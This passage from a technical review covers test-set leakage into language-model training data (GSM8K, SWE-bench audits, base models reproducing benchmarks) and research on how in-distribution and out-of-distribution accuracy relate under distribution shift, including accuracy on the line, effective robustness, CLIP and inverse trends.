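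If leakage caused the drops in accuracy, models with larger drops should also assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Zhang and colleagues found a moderate association, with exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but the models' accuracy barely fell. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that some developers overfitted in other ways, for example by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that scored best on it.

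The leading models' results do not prove that their training data were free of test problems. If a model can solve 95% of the problems without having seen them, leakage can raise its score by at most 5 percentage points. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose accuracy did not drop on new problems. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company kept test data out of that model's training alone, so they lean towards thinking it was good enough to solve the test problems without having seen them.

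### Leakage in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, leakage had also become a problem for benchmarks that the leading models had not yet mastered. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model must fix a real bug in public Python software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns per task. For at least some tasks, all three reproduced the original programmer's fix or specific wording from the task description. GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had done so in the strongest cases.

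The audit also found serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions, in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model with no prior knowledge of the tasks should therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 mentioned it by name in its written reasoning.

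OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less leakage. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are also broken. Neither audit measures how many points leakage adds to a model's score. Measuring that would require new tasks of the same kind.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found more extensive leakage in base models, which developers have trained on large amounts of text but not yet taught to follow instructions. They gave four such models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test set and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base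 reproduced 0.8% and 9%.

ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models over 20 benchmarks, 85.2%. When Qin and colleagues counted every leaked item as wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. This change in ranking comes from the penalty, so it doesn't show that ERNIE would rank last on new questions. Its GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17% under the same rule, although it could presumably have solved many of those problems without having seen them. A newly written test might narrow ERNIE's lead without reversing the order.

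*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, adding even a single copy of a mathematics test set to the training data brought a model's error on that test below what unlimited computing power should achieve with clean data. Further training on fresh data diluted the effect, which might explain results like Llemma's. The largest model in these experiments had 344 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

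### Telling the explanations apart

A fresh test set from the same distribution reveals leakage as well as reuse, because nobody can have trained a model on the new examples. But detecting reliance on spurious features requires a shifted test set, where those features no longer predict the label.

A shifted test set alone can't separate the effect of the shift from that of reuse or leakage, since an inflated score will fall there too. Suppose a model scores 92% on a public test set, 90% on a fresh one from the same distribution and 75% on a shifted one. Reuse and leakage then account for about 2 of the 17 lost points, and the shift accounts for the other 15. Some of those 15 points may come from harder examples, as happened on ImageNet, so the best shifted sets change only the suspected feature.

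Inflated scores can also look like a trade-off between in-distribution (ID) and shifted accuracy when there is no fresh ID test set. Suppose that one model scores 95% on the public test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 92% and 78%. If the first model scores only 91% on fresh ID data and the second still scores 92%, the second is better on both distributions.

Training data can also contain reworded versions of test items, and a fresh test set may not reveal their effect. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the language model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The model's accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the half it had not seen, but it did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. The model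 had become better at MuSR's kind of problem, so newly written MuSR problems would probably have shown the same gain. By the definitions used here, this is a real improvement in ID accuracy that didn't carry over to another distribution.

The detective puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement, since Olmo 3 scored 28% on them and guessing would give about 24%. But the result was similar for a benchmark of short programming problems, where training on reworded items raised accuracy on unseen problems by 7 points but generally did not help on HumanEval. Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's training data and found at least one equivalent of every problem in that programming benchmark. Standard filters, which look for matching strings of text, removed less than 1% of these equivalents.

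## Do more accurate models usually do better under distribution shift?

On the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, every model lost accuracy, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. To test whether the same holds for other shifts, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. They found that ID accuracy closely predicts OOD accuracy under several kinds of shift. The relation is looser in later comparisons that cover more shifts, but the two accuracies still tend to rise together.

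### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested each model on both ID and shifted data. The models ranged from simple methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, to dozens of deep networks. Some of the shifted datasets were rebuilt benchmarks or other image collections with the same classes, and one had artificial fog added to its images. In a pose estimation task, networks predicted an object's position and orientation in a rendered scene, and the shift changed the background texture.

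Two further shifts came from practical applications. In one, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 had to classify land use in images from 2016 to 2018. In the other, models trained on photographs from 243 automatic cameras had to identify animals in photographs from 48 other cameras. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD performance that a straight line accounts for.

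| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered objects (YCB) | Other background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
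| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a network's size, optimisation settings or training length, or training it on random subsets of the data, moved it along the line but not off it.

These lines are straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues apply the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$, to both accuracies:

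$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b$$

The best CIFAR-10 model in Recht and colleagues' comparison (98.4% ID, 95.5% OOD) and the much older one (85.6% ID, 73.1% OOD) show why the probit scale helps. A straight line through their raw percentages predicts an impossible OOD accuracy of −7% for a model with 40% ID accuracy. On the probit scale, the line through the same two models has a slope of about 1 and an offset of about −0.45. It predicts OOD accuracies of 24% for a model with 40% ID accuracy and 88% for one with 95%.

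### A Gaussian explanation

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple classification problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has an accuracy of $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert))$, so the probit of its accuracy is a signal-to-noise ratio.

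The shift multiplies the signal $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so the last fraction is typically about 0.003 with 100,000 dimensions. This leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every classifier. In Miller and colleagues' simulation the slope is 0.7, so a classifier with 95% ID accuracy should have an OOD probit of $0.7 \times 1.645 = 1.15$, or 87.5% OOD accuracy. Nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method fell on the same line, although the proof covers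 only linear classifiers.

The derivation fails if the direction of the shift is related to what the models have learned, or if the noise grows more in some directions than in others. The poisoning example violates the second condition, because only the blood test becomes noisier. Miller and colleagues checked this condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 test images. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variances and correlations as the images.

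### Tissue images and near-duplicates

The most striking exception in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used for tumour detection. The shifted test images come from a hospital not in the training data, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on the new hospital's images. A straight line relating ID to OOD accuracy explained only 40% of the variation, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not improve the fit.

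Varying the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining raised $R^2$ to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. It also raised OOD accuracy considerably. However, all these models had fairly high ID accuracy, so the result may not extend to weaker ones.

Some of the scatter could come from the test set. The new hospital's 85,054 image patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building large test sets from altered copies of a few CIFAR-10 images. With very few distinct originals, the line almost disappeared, and it returned as they added more. A test set with many images can therefore still give an unreliable picture of how in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are related.

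Near-duplicates can also distort the ID measurement. In an older version of the wildlife data, photographs from a single burst could land in both the training set and the ID test set. Pretrained models then had almost the same high ID scores but very different scores on new cameras. The newer version separates the photographs by date, and the linear relationship between the two scores is much clearer.

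### Models that succeed on the same examples

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on normal distributions. It requires that a stronger model rarely fail where a weaker one succeeds, and that the sets of examples separating the models have similar probabilities before and after the shift.

Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every example that the weaker ones get right. The second model then gets right an additional 10% of ID examples, and the third another 10%. If each of these two groups of examples makes up 8% of the new distribution, OOD accuracy also rises in equal steps, and the three models lie on a line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy.

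Neither condition is enough alone. If the first block grows to 40 points and the second vanishes, the OOD accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which are far from a line even though the models are still perfectly ordered. Mania and Sra also construct three models with the same ID accuracies as before but independent errors. A shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and its rebuilt test set could then give OOD accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model below the weakest.

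Real models are much closer to being ordered. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of the images. For about three-quarters of the pairs, the figure was less than 5%. Between the two ImageNet test sets, the probabilities of the relevant blocks fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from a margin of less than one percentage point.

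By a rough calculation from these figures, a five-point ID gain would guarantee an OOD gain of just under one point for perfectly ordered models. But if the stronger model failed on 3% of the images that the weaker one got right, OOD accuracy could fall by about one point despite the same ID gain. Mania and Sra's conditions therefore explain a trend across models of widely differing accuracy better than they explain which of two similarly accurate models does better OOD. The conditions also rely on the observed similarity between models but don't explain it.

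*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives an even simpler illustration, in which two test sets contain easy and hard examples in different proportions. Suppose three models score 90%, 95% and 98% on easy examples and 50%, 70% and 82% on hard ones. If the share of easy examples falls from 90% to 70%, their overall accuracies fall from 86.0%, 92.5% and 96.4% to 78.0%, 87.5% and 93.2%. Plotting each model's new accuracy against its old one gives three points exactly on a line, and the strongest model loses least, as on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set.

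### A comparison of 172 dataset pairs

*Accuracy on the Line* includes several rebuilt or closely related versions of the same benchmarks. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* covers more varied shifts, including some between photographs and drawings. It fine-tunes nine networks pretrained on ImageNet in many different ways on 36 datasets. Pairing datasets that share a task gives 172 combinations of a training distribution and a shifted one.

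Some plots of OOD against ID accuracy for these pairs show the rising, vertical or flat lines that Teney and colleagues also describe. The vertical lines are usually at an ID accuracy close to 100%. In other plots, the points form a cloud with no clear trend. None of the 172 pairs shows a systematic fall in OOD accuracy as ID accuracy rises.

The order of the networks by out-of-distribution accuracy appears to be largely random from one dataset to another. This suggests that the vertical lines don't appear because the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, since the same networks should then do best out of distribution on every dataset. The pattern resembles that of the BERT models, which scored alike on MNLI and very differently on HANS.

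*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* recommends maximising ID accuracy to maximise OOD accuracy. When OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy forms a rising line, this identifies the best model. On a flat line or in a cloud, it does no systematic harm but may achieve little. On a vertical line, it does not distinguish between models with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure based on ID data, including calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to artificial corruptions. Accuracy on a second shifted dataset predicted OOD accuracy even better.

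### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy, a new training method can improve it just by producing a better model overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, propose a measure that separates this effect from robustness to the shift. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts the OOD accuracy of ordinary models from their ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it exceeds the prediction:

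$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_P(f))$$

A model on the curve has $\rho = 0$, even if it loses a lot of accuracy under the shift. EfficientNet-L2, a network trained on 300 million additional images, has a positive $\rho$. The curve predicts that a model with its ImageNet accuracy will lose 8.6 points on the rebuilt test set. It lost 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

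Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The 86 models that used a robustness technique rarely did better on naturally collected images than their standard ImageNet accuracy predicted, even when they resisted artificial noise or blur. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 percentage points below its predicted accuracy.

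High effective robustness does not make a model useful. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can lift it above the line. If the best CIFAR-10 model guessed at random half the time, its in-distribution accuracy would fall from 98.4% to about 54%, and its OOD accuracy from 95.5% to about 53%. The line through the two CIFAR-10 models predicts an OOD accuracy of only 37% for a model with 54% in-distribution accuracy, so guessing would add 16 points of effective robustness.

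To detect such cases, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes a given model's OOD accuracy. For example, networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a model, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of consistency between similar video frames. Yet this training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average.

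Some researchers instead use the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses this ratio and warns that it can disagree with Taori and colleagues' measure when models differ in ID accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 models have ratios of 0.97 and 0.85, so the newer one looks more robust, although both have zero effective robustness relative to the line they lie on.

### Why did CLIP stand above the line?

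In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. It can classify images without training on labelled examples of the classes, by comparing each image with a phrase for every class, such as "a photo of a duck", and picking the closest match. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on the rebuilt test set, but CLIP lost only 6. It also did much better on several other shifts than its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

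In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for placing matching images and captions close together and other pairs far apart. The number of images was an unlikely cause, since training on random subsets in earlier experiments had changed accuracy without changing effective robustness.

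To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some models on the images with this text and others on the same images with class labels. Both followed roughly the same line on most shifts, well below CLIP. Starting with CLIP's own pretrained language component improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

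Fang and colleagues also did the reverse and removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned images on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with class labels found by searching the captions for class names, which worked for about 11% of the images. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

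Varying the phrases at test time increased effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, much as random guessing does. Other contrastive methods gave little or no benefit when the training images came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training distribution. Captions helped indirectly by making it possible to use varied images that nobody had labelled by hand.

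The experiments are strong evidence that the training images matter, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many other ways. ImageNet is also not CLIP's training distribution, so the accuracy plotted as CLIP's ID accuracy is actually accuracy on another out-of-distribution dataset. CLIP may be above the line partly because it never learned the regularities that give other models an advantage on the original ImageNet test.

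Miller and colleagues found something similar when they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without further training. These models lost less accuracy between the original CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. Fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10 put them back on the usual line. (Fine-tuning can likewise reduce the effective robustness of models such as CLIP.)

### Newer vision and language models

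In 2020, Taori and colleagues judged that even 1,000 times more training data left models far from closing the accuracy gap. Larger captioned datasets soon narrowed it. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) says CLIP's successors showed that, with enough data, models can reach human-level robustness at close to the best ImageNet accuracy. It also reports that comparisons of such models must control for the pretraining dataset.

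Researchers still use these kinds of test. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) treats ImageNet as in-distribution, and a rebuilt version of ImageNet, sketches, artworks and unusually difficult photographs as out-of-distribution. Those labels made sense for models trained only on ImageNet, but a model trained on images from the web may have seen many sketches and artworks. A small drop in its accuracy on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle kinds of images absent from its training data.

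*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) takes from earlier work the expectation that language models with better ID performance will usually have better OOD performance too. It tests whether a model that does well on one shifted test also does well on another. Since better models would tend to do well on both, it first removes the part of each result that ID performance predicts. The same reasoning led Taori and colleagues to effective robustness.

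*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) provides more direct evidence about a mild shift, in which an input's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Models answered reworded inputs more consistently on tasks where they performed well. The paper concludes that robustness may become less of a bottleneck as models improve. That is plausible for rewording, but even a perfectly consistent model could fail if the relation between inputs and labels changed.

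*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) provides a counterexample, using data from several sources where the relation between source and label changes after training. Across five training runs with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy in distribution did not predict worst-group accuracy out of distribution, but the size of the shift predicted it well. Five runs of one method show how much the seed matters, but they are a poor test of whether generally stronger models do better.

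Adversarial examples, which are images an attacker alters to exploit a model's weaknesses, remain a clear exception to the trend of OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy. Ordinary training gives little protection against them, however accurate the resulting model. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most resistant models on each benchmark score 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points below the median ordinary model on unaltered images. The models that do best on the altered images do have lower ID accuracy, but ordinary shifts, such as a change of camera or hospital, aren't designed to exploit a model's weaknesses.

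### What can a rising line hide?

In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can be strongly correlated whether models lose a little accuracy under shift or a lot. Fang and colleagues' CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M lies above the ImageNet line, yet its accuracy falls by almost half under the average shift. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that vision-language models with strong in-distribution results may still degrade sharply on medical images, charts or screenshots. Someone who needs 90% accuracy on such images can't tell from a model's rank whether it will reach that level.

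The best models can also change order under shift even when $R^2$ is high, since most of the variation comes from the difference between weak and strong models. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some shifts, OOD accuracy stays within one point of the curve's prediction. On the line through Recht and colleagues' two models, raising ID accuracy from 95% to 96% raises predicted OOD accuracy by about two points. Two models less than one ID point apart could therefore have the opposite order in OOD accuracy without contradicting the conjecture.

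The correlation has also been observed only among models that researchers have trained and plotted, and Teney and colleagues argue that these studies sampled too narrow a set. In the poisoning example, researchers who varied only the amount of training data would see ID and OOD performance improve together on average, as ERM converged to equal weights for the dose and the blood test. Their plot would probably not include the model that gives the test a weight of 0.1 and has a much lower OOD error.

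## When do the two accuracies move in opposite directions?

Teney and colleagues tested their objection to earlier studies by training models that ERM would not normally produce. On a dataset of tissue images, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. Other researchers have found that OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises when they add wrong labels to the training data or select only part of the OOD data.

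### Retraining the last layer on Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is the tumour detection dataset whose shifted images come from a new hospital. Its creators had trained ten copies of DenseNet-121, a standard image network, with different random seeds. Teney and colleagues took these ten networks, froze every layer except the last, which turns the earlier layers' features into a diagnosis, and retrained that layer from scratch. They used ten new seeds for each network and every training length from 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models.

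They then repeated the retraining with an extra term in the loss. Each run trains 24 last layers $g_1,\dots,g_{24}$ side by side on the same features $h$, and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

with $\lambda = 10$. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ lists how strongly each feature affects the output of classifier $i$. If two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, the dot product of their gradients is large, so the extra term pushes them to use different features. In the poisoning example, the gradient of $f_w$ is $(1-w, w)$. Two models with $w = 0.5$ have a dot product of 0.5, while a model that uses only the dose and one that uses only the blood test have a dot product of 0. The second pair has higher ID errors, but it covers possibilities that ERM would never visit.

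Teney and colleagues plotted the results separately for each of the ten networks. Among the diversified classifiers, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy and then falls, although the pattern is clearer for some networks than for others. Some of these classifiers have higher OOD accuracy and lower ID accuracy than any ERM model from the same network.

Among the ERM models, OOD accuracy also falls as ID accuracy rises for nearly every network. This trend comes from the number of epochs, since the retraining seed made little difference. But the ID accuracies are so close together that Teney and colleagues had to enlarge the plots to see it. Someone who trains models in the usual way would therefore see the inversion only over a narrow range of ID accuracies. Seeing it over a wide range requires a loss designed to make classifiers differ from one another, with settings chosen because they gave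 a wide range of ID accuracies.

The experiment also varies only how a model weights the features from its frozen layers. A network that could change its earlier layers might find features that work at every hospital. Teney and colleagues chose not to diversify whole networks because of the computation required, though methods that use knowledge about the task already avoid the trade-off.

### Five other datasets

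To see whether Camelyon17 was unusual, Teney and colleagues trained models on five more datasets. Instead of the diversifying loss, they used ERM and common variations of it, such as balancing the classes or training on blends of two examples. They repeated each run with ten seeds and recorded both accuracies after every epoch.

| Dataset | Task | What differs out of distribution | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
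|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort abstracts of research papers into 172 categories | The period | Clear trade-off, both within and between training methods |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | How often each bird appears on each background | Inverse, whether they retrained the whole network or only the last layer |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | How often comments about each group of people are toxic | Minimal trade-off when they retrained the last layer, more pronounced when they retrained the whole network |
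| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify yearbook portraits as male or female | The period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | The period | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, all except the hospital records. These include the yearbook portraits, where higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy except at the very top of the range. They consider even this small trade-off relevant because the leading models fall in that part of the range. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD measure is worst-group accuracy.

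Some of the trade-off on the research papers may come from label shift rather than spurious features. One method corrects a model's predictions for label shift, which raises accuracy on the later papers and lowers it on the earlier ones. Teney and colleagues also found that the best epoch for ID accuracy differs from the best epoch for OOD accuracy within a single method, which this correction would not explain.

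Teney and colleagues also looked for inverse patterns in published results. In one table by Gokhale and colleagues, they found an inverse pattern on three tests of natural language inference, a task with many known shortcuts, but a positive correlation on question answering, where the shifts were milder. This fits their view that inversions become more likely as shifts grow. Plots by Ramé and colleagues show bell-shaped curves instead of lines. Because Teney and colleagues were looking for examples of inverse patterns, these results don't show how common the patterns are, which they say is difficult to estimate.

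### Which models did earlier studies leave out?

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* found no inversions among 172 pairs, even though they occur on several popular datasets. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. They took their own ERM results on Camelyon17, kept only the models trained for 10 epochs, and put all ten networks on one plot. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line like the one in the earlier study.

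Pooling networks can hide a trend because the networks differ by more than each one changes during training. Suppose that, with further training, one network goes from 94% ID and 75% OOD accuracy to 95% and 72%, while another goes from 94% and 65% to 95% and 62%. Each gains one ID point and loses three OOD points, but plotted together, the results look like a vertical scatter. Earlier studies mostly varied the architecture to get different models, but Teney and colleagues argue that different architectures often share inductive biases and so make similar mistakes.

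A more serious problem is that choosing models by ID accuracy can hide how ID and OOD accuracy are related and discard the best OOD model. Lynch and colleagues, who made the image benchmark Spawrious, tuned every method for maximum ID accuracy and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All their methods scored between 98% and 99% in distribution. Teney and colleagues object that this design could not have revealed a correlation, because it includes only models with nearly the same ID accuracy. In the classification version of the poisoning example, the best ID accuracy is 83.3%. A researcher who kept only models within two points of that would discard the model with the best OOD accuracy in the table, 76.6%, because its ID accuracy is 78.0%.

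The sampling critique explains how studies could miss an inversion, but not how many they missed. Teney and colleagues reproduced the selection effect on one dataset, and the other 171 pairs might still show rising or flat trends with a wider range of models.

Selecting models by OOD accuracy doesn't always work better than selecting them by ID accuracy. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested selection rules on tasks that require a model to recombine familiar elements in new ways. For each training run, it compared the selected model's test accuracy with the best test accuracy at any point in the run. Selection by ID validation accuracy fell short by 9.26 points on average and selection by OOD validation accuracy by 9.97, a small difference compared with either shortfall.

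### Images that better models get wrong

A rising trend across a whole dataset can also hide images on which better models do worse. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) plots accuracy on each image against the models' overall accuracy. The curve rises or stays flat for most images but falls for some. For a photograph of a Dalmatian with a football, weaker networks give the expected label, "Dalmatian", while more accurate ones also recognise the ball, which leads them to the wrong label.

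Kaplun and colleagues used such curves to build the dataset CIFAR-10-Neg. They began with the test images of CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Better models naturally do worse on mislabelled images, so to filter these out they kept only the images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and picked the 100 images in each class on which accuracy fell most as the networks improved.

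As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. This fall was expected for ResNet-18, because it was used to select images on which accuracy fell. But DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, showed the same pattern, so the pattern is not limited to one architecture.

Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on CINIC-10 as a whole rises almost perfectly in line with accuracy on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10-Neg is a small, deliberately chosen exception. The reported fall also covers only fairly weak models, with CIFAR-10 accuracies between 60% and 80%. Even the much older method in Recht and colleagues' comparison scored 85.6% on CIFAR-10, so the fall is little evidence about whether going from 95% to 98% does any harm.

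Networks pretrained on ImageNet improved on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-Neg together, so gaining accuracy on one dataset does not require losing it on the other. Kaplun and colleagues also prove that if a Bayesian learner's assumptions about the data are correct, its expected performance on any single image never gets worse as its overall accuracy improves. They suggest that networks trained from scratch may get worse on some images because these networks start with the wrong assumptions.

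### Large subsets with a falling trend

CIFAR-10-Neg contains only 1,000 images, but similar subsets can be much larger. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for them in standard benchmarks with a method called OODSelect. Let $a$ be the list of ID accuracies of all the models, and $a_S$ the list of their accuracies on a subset $S$ of the OOD examples, both on the probit scale. For a chosen size $m$, the method looks for

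$$\min_{S:\,|S|=m} \mathrm{corr}(a, a_S)$$

There are too many subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to $m$. Salaudeen and colleagues used some of their models to choose the subset and others to measure the correlation, so the result can't depend on quirks of the models that guided the search.

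They call a correlation of −0.3 or lower an inversion. The table gives the largest subset that met this standard.

| Benchmark | OOD examples | Largest inverted subset | Share | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
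| VLCS (objects in photographs from another collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (animals at another camera) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full out-of-distribution set and −0.60 on the selected 55,000 images. Random subsets of the benchmarks gave strong positive correlations. The examples that models most often got wrong gave correlations near zero, so the selected subsets are not just collections of difficult or mislabelled cases.

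Three-quarters of a dataset can have a falling trend while the whole has a strongly rising one. For example, suppose that a stronger model is 2 points less accurate than a weaker one on the selected 77% of the X-rays and 20 points more accurate on the remaining 23%. Its overall OOD accuracy is then about 3 points higher. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, but not how far, so a correlation of −0.60 could occur with a loss of a fraction of a point or of many points.

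Some inverted subset also exists whenever the models are not perfectly ordered. With two models, it can be made from the examples that only the weaker one gets right. This doesn't explain why the selected subsets are so large, or why the pattern recurs in models that played no part in the selection. Salaudeen and colleagues take both as evidence of hidden structure or shortcuts in the data, and the content of the subsets gives some support. In Terra Incognita, the selected images tend to show partly hidden bobcats or come from an infrared camera, while the excluded ones, like the training data, show bobcats in the centre of the picture in daylight. Among the X-rays, models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged middle section of the chest. But the selection changed the mix of patients only modestly,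 with one category of pleural findings rising from 61% of the full set to 68% of the subset. These patterns do not identify the feature that causes the inversion.

A subset is another possible distribution $Q$. A hospital whose patients resemble the full OOD set should still prefer models with higher ID accuracy, but one that mostly sees patients like those in the selected subset may do better with a model that has lower ID accuracy.

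### Training on wrong labels

Errors in the training labels can also make the two accuracies move in opposite directions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose when networks memorised wrong labels and the inputs contained irrelevant or spurious features.

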